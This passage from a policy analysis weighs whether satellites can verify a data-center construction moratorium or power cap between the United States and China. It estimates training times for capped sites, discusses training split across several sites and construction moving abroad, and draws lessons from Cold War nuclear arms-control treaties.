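| Factor of 1.4, expected for 80% of estimates | 0.57–1.12 GW | Above 1.4 GW | Below 0.71 GW |
| 77–118% of a reference value, seen in practice | 0.68–1.04 GW | Above 1.18 GW | Below 0.77 GW |

Even the narrowest range leaves some chance that the site, estimated at 0.8 gigawatts, is over the cap. That chance is about one in five if errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale and 80 percent fall within a factor of 1.4. The site probably complies, and a government would be justified in asking about it but not in making an accusation. The chance that the site is over the cap would be higher if the builder had tried to make it look small.

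Whether satellite estimates are accurate enough depends on the cap's purpose. A builder might get away with 1.3 gigawatts, but not with 5. Satellites can probably be used to enforce a cap meant to stop sites several times larger than today's, but they can't if a difference of 20 percent would be dangerous. A rule based on the number of visible transformers, as in the earlier example, would reduce disputes over estimates.

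The clause would also have to specify which kind of power counts. Epoch AI at one point listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 946 megawatts of IT power, just under a gigawatt. A whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the facility's total was already about 1.2 gigawatts. A later version of the list puts its IT power at 1,246 megawatts, which is over the limit by either measure. A treaty monitor would need to know whether the company had added equipment or the analysts had revised their estimate, because only added equipment would be a new violation.

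### Hidden sites and a test

The owners of Ajman, Colossus and the sites Epoch describes had mostly announced them or filed permits for them. A state violating an agreement could bury, disguise or split up its data centers, or mask their heat. Hiding a gigawatt site would presumably take several of these methods and be expensive. Hiding 50 megawatts would be easier, and Epoch's error rates don't show how often it would succeed. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plays the adversary and looks for ways around a verification system.

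A blind search would resolve much of the uncertainty about what satellites can find and measure. A referee would choose several regions with data centers whose operators had privately confirmed their locations, opening dates and power capacities. Analysts would get the satellite images but no news, permits or company statements. The regions would also contain warehouses, smelters and Bitcoin mines, so that the referee could count false alarms as well as misses.

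The referee could release old images month by month and record when the analysts first called a site a data center. This would measure how many months before opening they can identify a site, replacing guesses about warning time. The referee could also compare their power estimates with meter readings that nobody had used to build the model. The test should include Chinese sites, or at least sites outside the United States, since habits analysts learned on Texas sites may not work elsewhere.

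A test of how well analysts can find data centers would need to include a fairly large number of sites. Even if analysts found all 30 sites in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. A second round could include sites that another team had tried to disguise, at least on paper or in altered images.

If analysts found nearly every large site before its roof was on, advocates of inspection would have to concede part of their argument. If analysts easily found gigawatt campuses but missed half the 50-megawatt sites, negotiators could keep the cap and raise the moratorium's threshold.

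## Whether a limit on buildings and power limits AI

AI could advance a long way even if both governments kept a moratorium or a power cap perfectly and satellites confirmed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even robust proof of compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. Whether a limit on buildings or power achieves its purpose depends first on how much training can be done in the buildings it allows.

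### How long a capped site needs for a frontier run

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google's Omaha site had 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and the same mix of chips would have about 84,000.

1. It would hold about 84,000 H100-equivalents.
2. If each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and spends 40 percent of that speed on useful work, the site does about 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.
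3. Grok 4, a model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The site would need about 15 million seconds to match it, or 170 days.

A 1-gigawatt site would need 17 days. It would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 50 minutes.

These results depend on several assumptions, and the table changes one at a time.

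| Assumption | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 170 days | 17 days |
| The limit counts the whole facility's power, 1.2 times its IT power | 210 days | 21 days |
| Chips reach 30 percent of top speed | 230 days | 23 days |
| Chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed | 90 days | 9 days |
| Half the chips do other work | 340 days | 34 days |

The size of Grok 4's training run is also uncertain, because xAI's public statements about it are often vague, as Epoch AI cautions. If the run were half the estimated size, all the times in the table would halve.

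The last row is probably closest to how companies behave. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its computing power to serve users. It also quotes Epoch's Josh You, who said that using around half the company's chips for three months on one run would be "pretty irresponsible". A government in a race might care less about serving customers.

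In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) made a similar calculation for the largest data center of the time. The site could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, so it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in under six weeks.

A 1-gigawatt cap would hinder much larger runs. In 100 days, a 1-gigawatt site with Omaha's chips could do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times Grok 4's total. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would outgrow such a site a little more than a year after Grok 4. This estimate assumes that chips stay the same and each run uses only one site.

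### New chips in the same buildings

Each building at Omaha has about 79 megawatts of IT power, but the later ones have far more computing capacity. The figures for the last two buildings are Epoch's projections.

| Building | Opening | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
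| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

With all five buildings open, the site would use about 1.7 times as much electricity as it does now and have 4.5 times the computing power. A 100-megawatt site filled with chips like those projected for building 5 could match Grok 4's training run in about four weeks instead of 170 days. The 1972 limits on missile launchers had a similar gap because they didn't restrict the number of warheads on each missile.

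A power cap could offset gains in computing power per megawatt by falling over time. Epoch projects that Omaha's average computing power per megawatt will rise by a factor of about 2.7 by mid-2028. To keep the computing power of the largest permitted site constant, a cap that began at 1 gigawatt would have to fall to about 370 megawatts. Operators of existing sites would then have to remove cooling equipment and transformers, which satellites could detect. They would surely object to dismantling equipment they had just paid for.

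A construction moratorium would do more at Omaha, since all the projected growth comes from new buildings. In May 2026 the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty. If construction stopped and Google kept the same chips, the site would stay at 199,000 H100-equivalents instead of reaching 904,000.

Google could also replace the chips. If it filled the three existing buildings with chips like those projected for building 5, the site would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch projects with all five buildings. Epoch doesn't predict such a refit, and it might be difficult because Google would have to scrap working chips and buy enough new ones for three buildings instead of two, and the old halls might need different cooling. But the illustrative moratorium clause would allow it, as long as the buildings, cooling plant and power supply stayed within the permitted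 size.

The operator could replace a site's chips gradually. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained models on two generations of its chips at once, running at different speeds, and got results as good as with a single type. A site with only some of its chips replaced could therefore use old and new chips in the same training run.

### Training across several sites

A site power cap is much weaker if companies can train one model across several sites. In the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the model, works through its share of a batch of data, and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results and update every copy before starting the next batch. Distant sites need fast links for this, because their chips sit idle while the results are exchanged.

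Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for splitting a 10-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, across 23 sites. Each site would be next to an American gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them. The sites would take about five seconds to process each batch and, with enough fiber, less than a quarter of a second to exchange their results, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

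This design is hypothetical, but every site in it would comply with a 1-gigawatt cap. The illustrative ceiling of 20 large sites would rule out the 23-site version, but a company could comply by using 10 sites of 1 gigawatt each. Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since linked sites add engineering problems, permits and points of failure, but the cap would rule out campuses above 1 gigawatt.

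Microsoft is already linking large sites. In its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company has built a dedicated network to join its Fairwater data centers, which include the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. Both are Microsoft's accounts of its own product, and neither shows how much a run slows down when it spans the two states.

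Other methods need much less fiber. In a technique called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated changes. Douillard reports that Google used a version of it to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) across four American regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Google considers achievable with existing connections. Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests when trained this way, against 64.4 percent with ordinary training. Google hasn't shown this at the largest scale. In the technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the results for millions of chips came from simulations, while the real experiments used thousands.

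*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a smaller, less successful experiment that trained a language model across three supercomputers with different hardware. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Communication added only 6 percent to the running time, so slow links probably weren't the main problem. The experiment used one small model, and the paper presents the method as a way to combine scattered computing time, not yet as a rival to training in one place.

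Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research on DiLoCo in which splitting a training run among eight groups of chips had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that held for large models, eight 100-megawatt sites with Omaha's chips could match Grok 4 in about 32 days, compared with about 22 days without the loss and 170 days for one site.

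A state could also use sites too small for the limit to cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run split over 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Even if this cost 30 percent more than training in one place, a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford it. Each site would need only about 7 megawatts, so a moratorium that starts at 50 megawatts would allow all 20 to be built.

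Pooling thousands of small computers over the ordinary internet is a more distant prospect. The largest such runs have used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models. They have been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch doubts they will catch up this decade, because the projects behind them are unlikely to gather enough chips. For now, thousands of volunteers' computers matter much less to an agreement than a few dozen well-connected data centers.

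Linking sites weakens a moratorium less than it weakens a cap, because a cap lets a company keep adding permitted sites to link, while a moratorium mainly limits it to the sites it already has. Those existing sites still hold a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If all of them could work together at the speed assumed above, which they couldn't in practice, they would match Grok 4's training run in about a day.

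### Better algorithms and heavier use of finished models

Better algorithms also weaken these limits, perhaps much faster than the threefold yearly improvement assumed in the MIRI draft. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The 100-megawatt site that needs 170 days today could train an equally capable model next year in about 57 days at the low estimate, or three days at the high one. With estimates this far apart, nobody can say with confidence how long a fixed limit on power would stay useful.

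Barnett, who is on MIRI's team, thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably need some limits on AI research, which satellites can't check.

Companies can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer or running more copies at once. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If such a model could do AI research, it might speed up progress using existing chips alone, which neither a moratorium nor a power cap would prevent.

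Training now includes more work that can be split among separate sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the scores of those attempts to improve it. Producing the attempts takes a large share of the computing, and separate sites can do it without constant communication. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect that combined the output of more than 800 machines or clusters. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, limiting the size of a single site will probably restrain them less.

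### Whether construction would move abroad

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that companies would respond to an American moratorium by building in other countries. Data centers mainly need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and many governments want them. The article gives the example of Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of the energy and land they use, and lifted the pause in 2022.

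Singapore had been adding roughly 150 megawatts of data center capacity a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. The law firm Rajah & Tann (2022) puts the country's total in 2021 at about 1,000 megawatts. Growth continued at first because companies could finish projects already approved. JLL, a property company, lists data centers that opened in 2021 and 2022, and one that Meta planned to open in 2023.

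Meanwhile, construction grew quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. DC Byte (2024), a market research company, counted more than 1,500 megawatts there in February 2024, most of it from the previous three years. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2024) credits Singapore's moratorium with creating the conditions for this growth, and South China Morning Post's *Singapore spillover of data centres benefits Malaysia’s Johor* reports that businesses there also linked the two. Singapore still rations new capacity, and in 2026 it provisionally awarded 200 megawatts, far less than companies had sought. Fitch Ratings expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

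The Singapore case is good evidence that construction can move, but it doesn't show how much moved. The Johor total includes early-stage projects, some of which companies may never finish. At 150 megawatts a year, a three-year pause would have kept about 450 megawatts from being built in Singapore, less than a third of Johor's total. Johor would probably have attracted some of the rest anyway.

Singapore was also a single small country, and it wasn't trying to slow AI. A moratorium between the United States and China would cover the two countries where developers do most frontier work, and it could also apply to their companies' projects abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta alone own around a third of the world's AI computing power, so American law could reach a large share of it wherever it was.

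The moratorium clause would have to cover construction in other countries explicitly. The illustrative version says that "neither party shall begin building", which a company might read as leaving it free to build in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf. A broader version could forbid companies from either country to build, finance or rent a large new data center anywhere. Satellites can photograph a data center in Malaysia as easily as one in Virginia, but they can't show who owns the building or rents the chips. A local firm could build the site and lease it to an American or Chinese AI company.

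Controls on chip exports could help, because a foreign data center isn't much use for AI without advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and pressure countries that stay out. Satellites can't follow a shipment of chips, so verifying these controls would require trade records and other intelligence. Asterisk adds that long-lasting export controls push other countries to develop their own chips.

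MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Those guesses concern a halt to AI development, which is much stricter than a halt to construction. Still, they suggest displacement is a smaller problem for a 24-month moratorium than for a permanent one. Asterisk cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years, which is less than Meta plans for its Louisiana site alone.

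### How much time a limit could buy

A coarse limit could be worthwhile even if AI kept advancing, provided it slowed the growth of computing power and made further progress more expensive. Refitting old halls, laying fiber and losing a third of the computing power by splitting a training run all cost money. Even Asterisk accepts that a moratorium might slow data center growth somewhat.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to turn slower growth in computing into a delay. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure. In their model,

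growth in time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth in computing power

Here *e* is how strongly more training raises the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. The term *r* accounts for the computing power researchers need for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A limit on power would then slow the improvement of algorithms as well, which partly answers Barnett's concern.

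Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which developers had used the same methods with different amounts of computing power. The fit was fairly good, but they don't consider it decisive. The model also assumes that computing power, not research labor, holds progress back. With human researchers added, halving the growth in computing power cuts progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the model excludes AI systems that speed up research without more chips, the case Barnett worries about most.

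One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. METR has measured faster progress since that forecast, so both dates may be too late. Slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones, and this pattern is probably more reliable than the dates.

By the same reasoning, a 24-month moratorium might delay AI progress by roughly eight months. At Omaha, extra power accounts for about a third of the projected growth rate of computing, and better chips account for the rest. If a moratorium removed only that third, AI would make about 16 months' progress in 24 months.

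The gain could be larger if a moratorium limited frontier training to the growth in computing power per megawatt. Frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year, while computing power per megawatt at Omaha rises only about 1.65-fold a year in Epoch's projection. At that slower rate, 24 months would bring only seven or eight months' progress at the earlier rate, a gain of about 16 months. But companies could offset some of this by linking sites, giving more of their chips to training or running them for longer. If they refitted old buildings quickly, the moratorium might gain almost no time. Letting them finish half-built sites would reduce the gain further, since new halls would keep opening during the first year or more, as they did in Singapore.

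Measuring how much the limit delayed AI would require a forecast, made before the limit began, of progress without it. Independent forecasters could publish the growth they expected in computing power and in time horizons, and then compare both with what happened. The delay would be the number of months by which a milestone, such as a one-month time horizon, arrived later than forecast. The forecast would have to include slowdowns that companies already expected, such as OpenAI's, so that they were not counted as effects of the limit.

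If total power capacity stayed flat while newer chips kept selling, operators would probably be refitting old data halls. Satellites could show whether capacity had stopped growing. Epoch AI already uses chip sales, with a delay for installation, to estimate how much computing power is in use. Records of which chips operators had replaced would confirm the refitting, but an agreement without access to data centers wouldn't provide them.

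Asterisk also raises the question of what governments would do with the time. Eight months would be enough to exchange lists of sites and test how well satellites can find the sites, but not to develop secure monitoring features for chips, which MIRI's team expects to take two to five years.

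## What happened to arms control agreements that began with what could be seen

A construction moratorium that gained eight months would be worth more if it led to a stricter agreement. Its supporters expect that two governments would find it easier to accept inspectors after keeping to a limit that satellites can check. Critics fear that leaders would claim success, public concern would fade, and the weak limit would take the place of a strong one.

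Between 1963 and 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union made three nuclear agreements that each side checked only from outside the other's territory. Stricter verification followed all three, but only after 16 to 33 years. Political change in Moscow probably did more to bring it about than the first agreements did.

| First agreement | What it limited | What it left out | Later agreement with stricter checks |
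|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996, still not in force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads and bombers | START I, 1991 |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests | New protocols to the same treaty, 1990 |

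### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet government originally wanted to ban nuclear tests first and agree on controls later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. In 1956 Premier Nikolai Bulganin told President Eisenhower that secret testing was impossible because other countries would record any explosion. Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were sure to be noticed.

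From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear testing without a treaty or inspectors. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. Better sensors wouldn't have saved the moratorium, since the Soviet government broke it openly. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

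Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban. Seismographs picked up underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the American and British governments wanted to visit suspicious sites. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he might accept two or three visits a year, according to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. The Americans reduced their demand to seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search and who could serve on the teams, so agreeing on five visits wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

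In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests, an idea his government had rejected the year before, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. It banned all nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It included peaceful explosions because outsiders would have had trouble telling them from weapon tests. A moratorium on all large data centers would similarly avoid the need to tell permitted uses from banned ones.

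Testing continued underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive, but "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race." The State Department reached a similar judgment about the treaty's effect on weapons development, though it credits the treaty with setting a precedent.

It is harder to say whether the partial ban delayed a complete one. Fear of fallout had driven much of the public demand for a test ban, so by removing most of the fallout, the treaty probably reduced the pressure for a complete ban. But talks on a complete ban were deadlocked in 1963, so the partial treaty didn't replace one that governments were about to sign. A data center moratorium could similarly reduce pressure for a broader AI agreement if it satisfied voters who mainly object to the buildings.

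The drafters included the larger goal in the treaty and a procedure for pursuing it, but these achieved little without a government that wanted to use them. The preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and Article II lets a third of them call a conference to amend the treaty. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed an amendment to ban underground tests as well. The conference met in January 1991, but any amendment needed the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and the American government made clear it would block this one.

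The complete ban came after testing had largely stopped. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, halted Soviet tests in 1991, and the U.S. Congress responded with a moratorium law in 1992. The Clinton administration then extended the halt and sought a treaty. Diplomats could draw on two decades of monitoring work, which the scientists had continued even when no such treaty was in sight. The U.S. Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and nine of the countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

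### The launcher freeze of 1972

The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed with the ABM Treaty in May 1972, is the closest precedent for a construction moratorium. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could finish those already under construction and could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
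|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The freeze stopped a Soviet buildup and required little change to American plans. During the talks the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the United States had not added any since 1967. The United States could accept the lower totals because it had more warheads, according to the U.S. Defense Department's official history, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

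Article V repeated the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide things from them. The agreement left out weapons that satellites would have struggled to count. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because their numbers would be hard to verify. The Soviet side refused, and the Americans settled for a unilateral statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

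Article IV let both sides modernize their missiles. They could put a new missile in an old silo as long as they didn't increase the silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. The illustrative moratorium on data centers has the same gap, since it would let operators put new chips in existing ones.

The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of the American land-based missiles would carry them by 1975. The Minuteman III carried three warheads. If half of the 1,054 silos held missiles with three warheads and the rest held missiles with one, the total would be about 2,100 warheads, but satellite images would still show 1,054 silos.

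In a study for the Wilson Center, the historian Stephan Kieninger calls the decision to let these warheads go ahead "the MIRV mistake." The freeze didn't cause that decision, because the American program was under way before the talks ended, but it didn't slow the program either. Each new warhead made the number of launchers a poorer measure of what the other side could destroy.

The agreement was meant to last only five years, and Article VII required both sides to keep negotiating. The American delegation warned that failure to agree on more complete limits in that time could give the United States grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The five years ended in 1977 without a successor agreement. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. An expiry date on an AI moratorium would similarly force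 a decision, but the parties might extend the moratorium or let it lapse instead of accepting inspectors.

### From SALT II to inspectors at missile bases

SALT II, signed in 1979, seven years after SALT I, dealt with part of the problem of missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) without on-site inspections. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), it limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, of which at most 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVs. Each side could monitor such limits by watching the other's missile tests as well as its silos. A second agreement can therefore be stricter than the first even if both rely on outside observation.

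The U.S. Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments observed the treaty anyway until 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 brought in inspectors and required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could visit the places where the missiles were destroyed, as well as the missile bases and support facilities named in an accompanying memorandum. They could also keep watch outside former missile plants. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and its inspection rules ran to 74 pages.

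The INF Treaty does not fit a steady progression from satellite monitoring to on-site inspection. SALT had not covered intermediate-range missiles, so there was no earlier limit on them verified by remote monitoring alone. The INF Treaty also banned a whole class of weapons, and as Coe and Vaynman observed, a total ban needs closer monitoring than a ceiling. The kind of limit Reagan and Gorbachev wanted may explain the inspections better than any habit of cooperation built up since 1972.

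Technology explains less, because visiting a missile base and weighing vehicles outside a factory did not require a breakthrough. A Soviet leader had become willing to let Americans do it. SALT may still have helped, because by 1987 both governments had a model for a joint commission to handle complaints and officials who knew how to write definitions and counting rules. That would have made an inspection treaty quicker to write once both leaders wanted one, though nobody can say how much quicker.

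The INF Treaty provided for inspections, but it still collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations that their joint commission couldn't resolve.

### A limit that neither side could measure well

In the spring of 1974 an American delegation flew to Moscow expecting a few days of technical talks. They stayed for five weeks and produced a treaty under which each side would stop testing weapons underground above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, the delegation's deputy head, describes the talks in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

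The delegations left the yield limit to their leaders. Roland Timerbaev, the deputy head of the Soviet team, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he expected about 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and that a limit of a megaton would have been hard to justify to other countries. The 150-kiloton limit ruled out some testing. According to Ifft, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 explosions above that level between 1972 and 1976, before the limit took effect.

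Measuring the explosions was harder than agreeing on a limit on their power. A distant seismograph records how much the ground shakes, which depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The treaty therefore required each side to give the other data on its test sites, including the actual power of some earlier tests. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, which the U.S. Senate did not approve. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, and they did so for years without the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

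American officials were soon accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. In the 1980s they put the uncertainty in their yield estimates at about a factor of two, so a test that appeared to be 200 kilotons could have been between 100 and 400. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Soviets appeared to be in violation and accused the Carter administration of withholding facts. Scientists couldn't refute such charges, because the data were consistent with both violation and compliance.

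British seismologists calculated lower yields for Soviet tests than their American colleagues did. The hard rock at the Soviet site absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test shook the ground more than an American test of the same size. After years of what Ifft calls "yield wars", American specialists accepted that the British figures were more accurate. Ifft still doesn't know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, or how often the Americans did by accident.

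Satellite estimates of data center power could cause the same quarrel if methods developed on American sites consistently misjudged Chinese ones. The 1974 negotiators did anticipate small errors, and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. A power cap would need a similar allowance, but it would have to work differently because an oversized data center, unlike an explosion, keeps running.

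### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan inherited the unratified 1974 treaty and canceled talks on a complete test ban. When Gorbachev pressed for a complete ban in 1986, Reagan offered to discuss further limits step by step if the two countries first fixed the 1974 treaty's verification, and Gorbachev agreed.

The solution was to measure explosions from close up. Technicians drilled a second hole near the one holding the bomb and lowered a cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable as it traveled, and the wave's speed showed the size of the explosion. Soviet scientists used this method to measure an American test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists used it to measure a Soviet test in Kazakhstan that September. Ifft reports that the results satisfied both sides.

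New protocols allowed such measurements for tests above 50 kilotons, inspections for tests above 35 kilotons, and three monitoring stations in each country. The treaty entered into force with these protocols in December 1990. The Soviets monitored two American tests before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules because Gorbachev had already halted Soviet testing.

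American scientists had developed the cable method in the mid-1970s, but it went unused at the Soviet test site for more than a decade because foreigners could not get near a Soviet bomb. So again the political change mattered most, although permission to get close would have been less useful without the method. The 1974 treaty also helped, because the quarrel over its 150-kiloton limit showed both sides exactly what they needed to measure.

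Of the three cases, this one gives both camps the most support. The two governments first agreed on a crude limit, then repaired it after its weaknesses became obvious. But Reagan also used the repair work as an alternative to talks on a complete ban. At the time, supporters of testing feared that the treaty would lead to a complete ban, while many arms controllers feared that it would delay one. Ifft thinks both groups turned out to be partly right.

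A similar experiment would suit AI. Each government could choose one of its own data centers and let the other connect a power meter to it for a week. They could then compare the readings with the visiting government's satellite estimate. The operator could run routine work that week to avoid revealing anything sensitive. A single visit might settle years of argument about cooling equipment, though it would go beyond a remote-only agreement.

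### After New START

Nuclear verification has since weakened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April that nothing had replaced it.

In November 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to keep the treaty's limits without its inspectors. In the first step, both sides would recommit to the limits, resume exchanging data, and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. The second step would add cooperative measures, which the proposal calls "cooperative technical means".

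The observing country might choose a few missile silos and a time window in which the other country had to open them for a passing satellite. Governments could limit how many times a year this happened. To limit warheads, they could count each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number, or display the warheads to a satellite. The observing country couldn't confirm from satellite images that the displayed warheads were real, but it could establish a maximum number.

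Even photographs of a submarine with its hatches open don't always show whether it is carrying missiles. In one commercial photograph, the shapes inside the tubes could be missiles or protective water seals. American spy satellites take sharper images. One that Trump posted in 2019 showed that they could capture details of 10 centimeters or less, about a third the size that most high-resolution commercial satellites can show. But a government that relies on secret images can't easily show its evidence to anyone else.

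For a construction moratorium, the equivalent rule might require half-built data halls to stay roofless. Satellites could then confirm that nobody was installing chips, though owners would object to leaving the buildings exposed to rain.

The proposal's strongest evidence is a State Department assessment from January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended the treaty. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The Federation takes this to show that satellites and other remote means can detect significant violations without the other side's cooperation. But American inspectors had visited Russia's forces for years, so the analysts already knew the bases, the types of missile and the usual routines. Nobody has a comparable record for Chinese or American data centers, so an AI agreement that began with satellites would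 lack some of the knowledge that made remote monitoring of Russia work.

The Federation presents its plan as an interim measure and hopes that inspectors will return when relations improve. It thinks fewer visits would then be needed, because satellites could track changes between them. This is a modest version of the argument for beginning with what can be seen. The remote agreement keeps some contact and limits in place while governments wait for relations to improve, but the Federation doesn't claim that the agreement would improve them.

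### What three cases can show

The dates are the best evidence of why stricter agreements followed the first ones. The first agreements came in 1963, 1972 and 1974, but the INF Treaty, the new test ban protocols, START I and the complete test ban all came between 1987 and 1996. If each first agreement had built trust at its own pace until a stricter one was possible, the later agreements would probably have been more spread out. Their clustering suggests a common cause, and the obvious candidates are Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War.

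This also means the three cases are close to being a single case. Even three independent successes would prove little, since a method that worked only 37 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding three times in a row. These cases are also easy to remember partly because something came of them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 never led to inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspection system.

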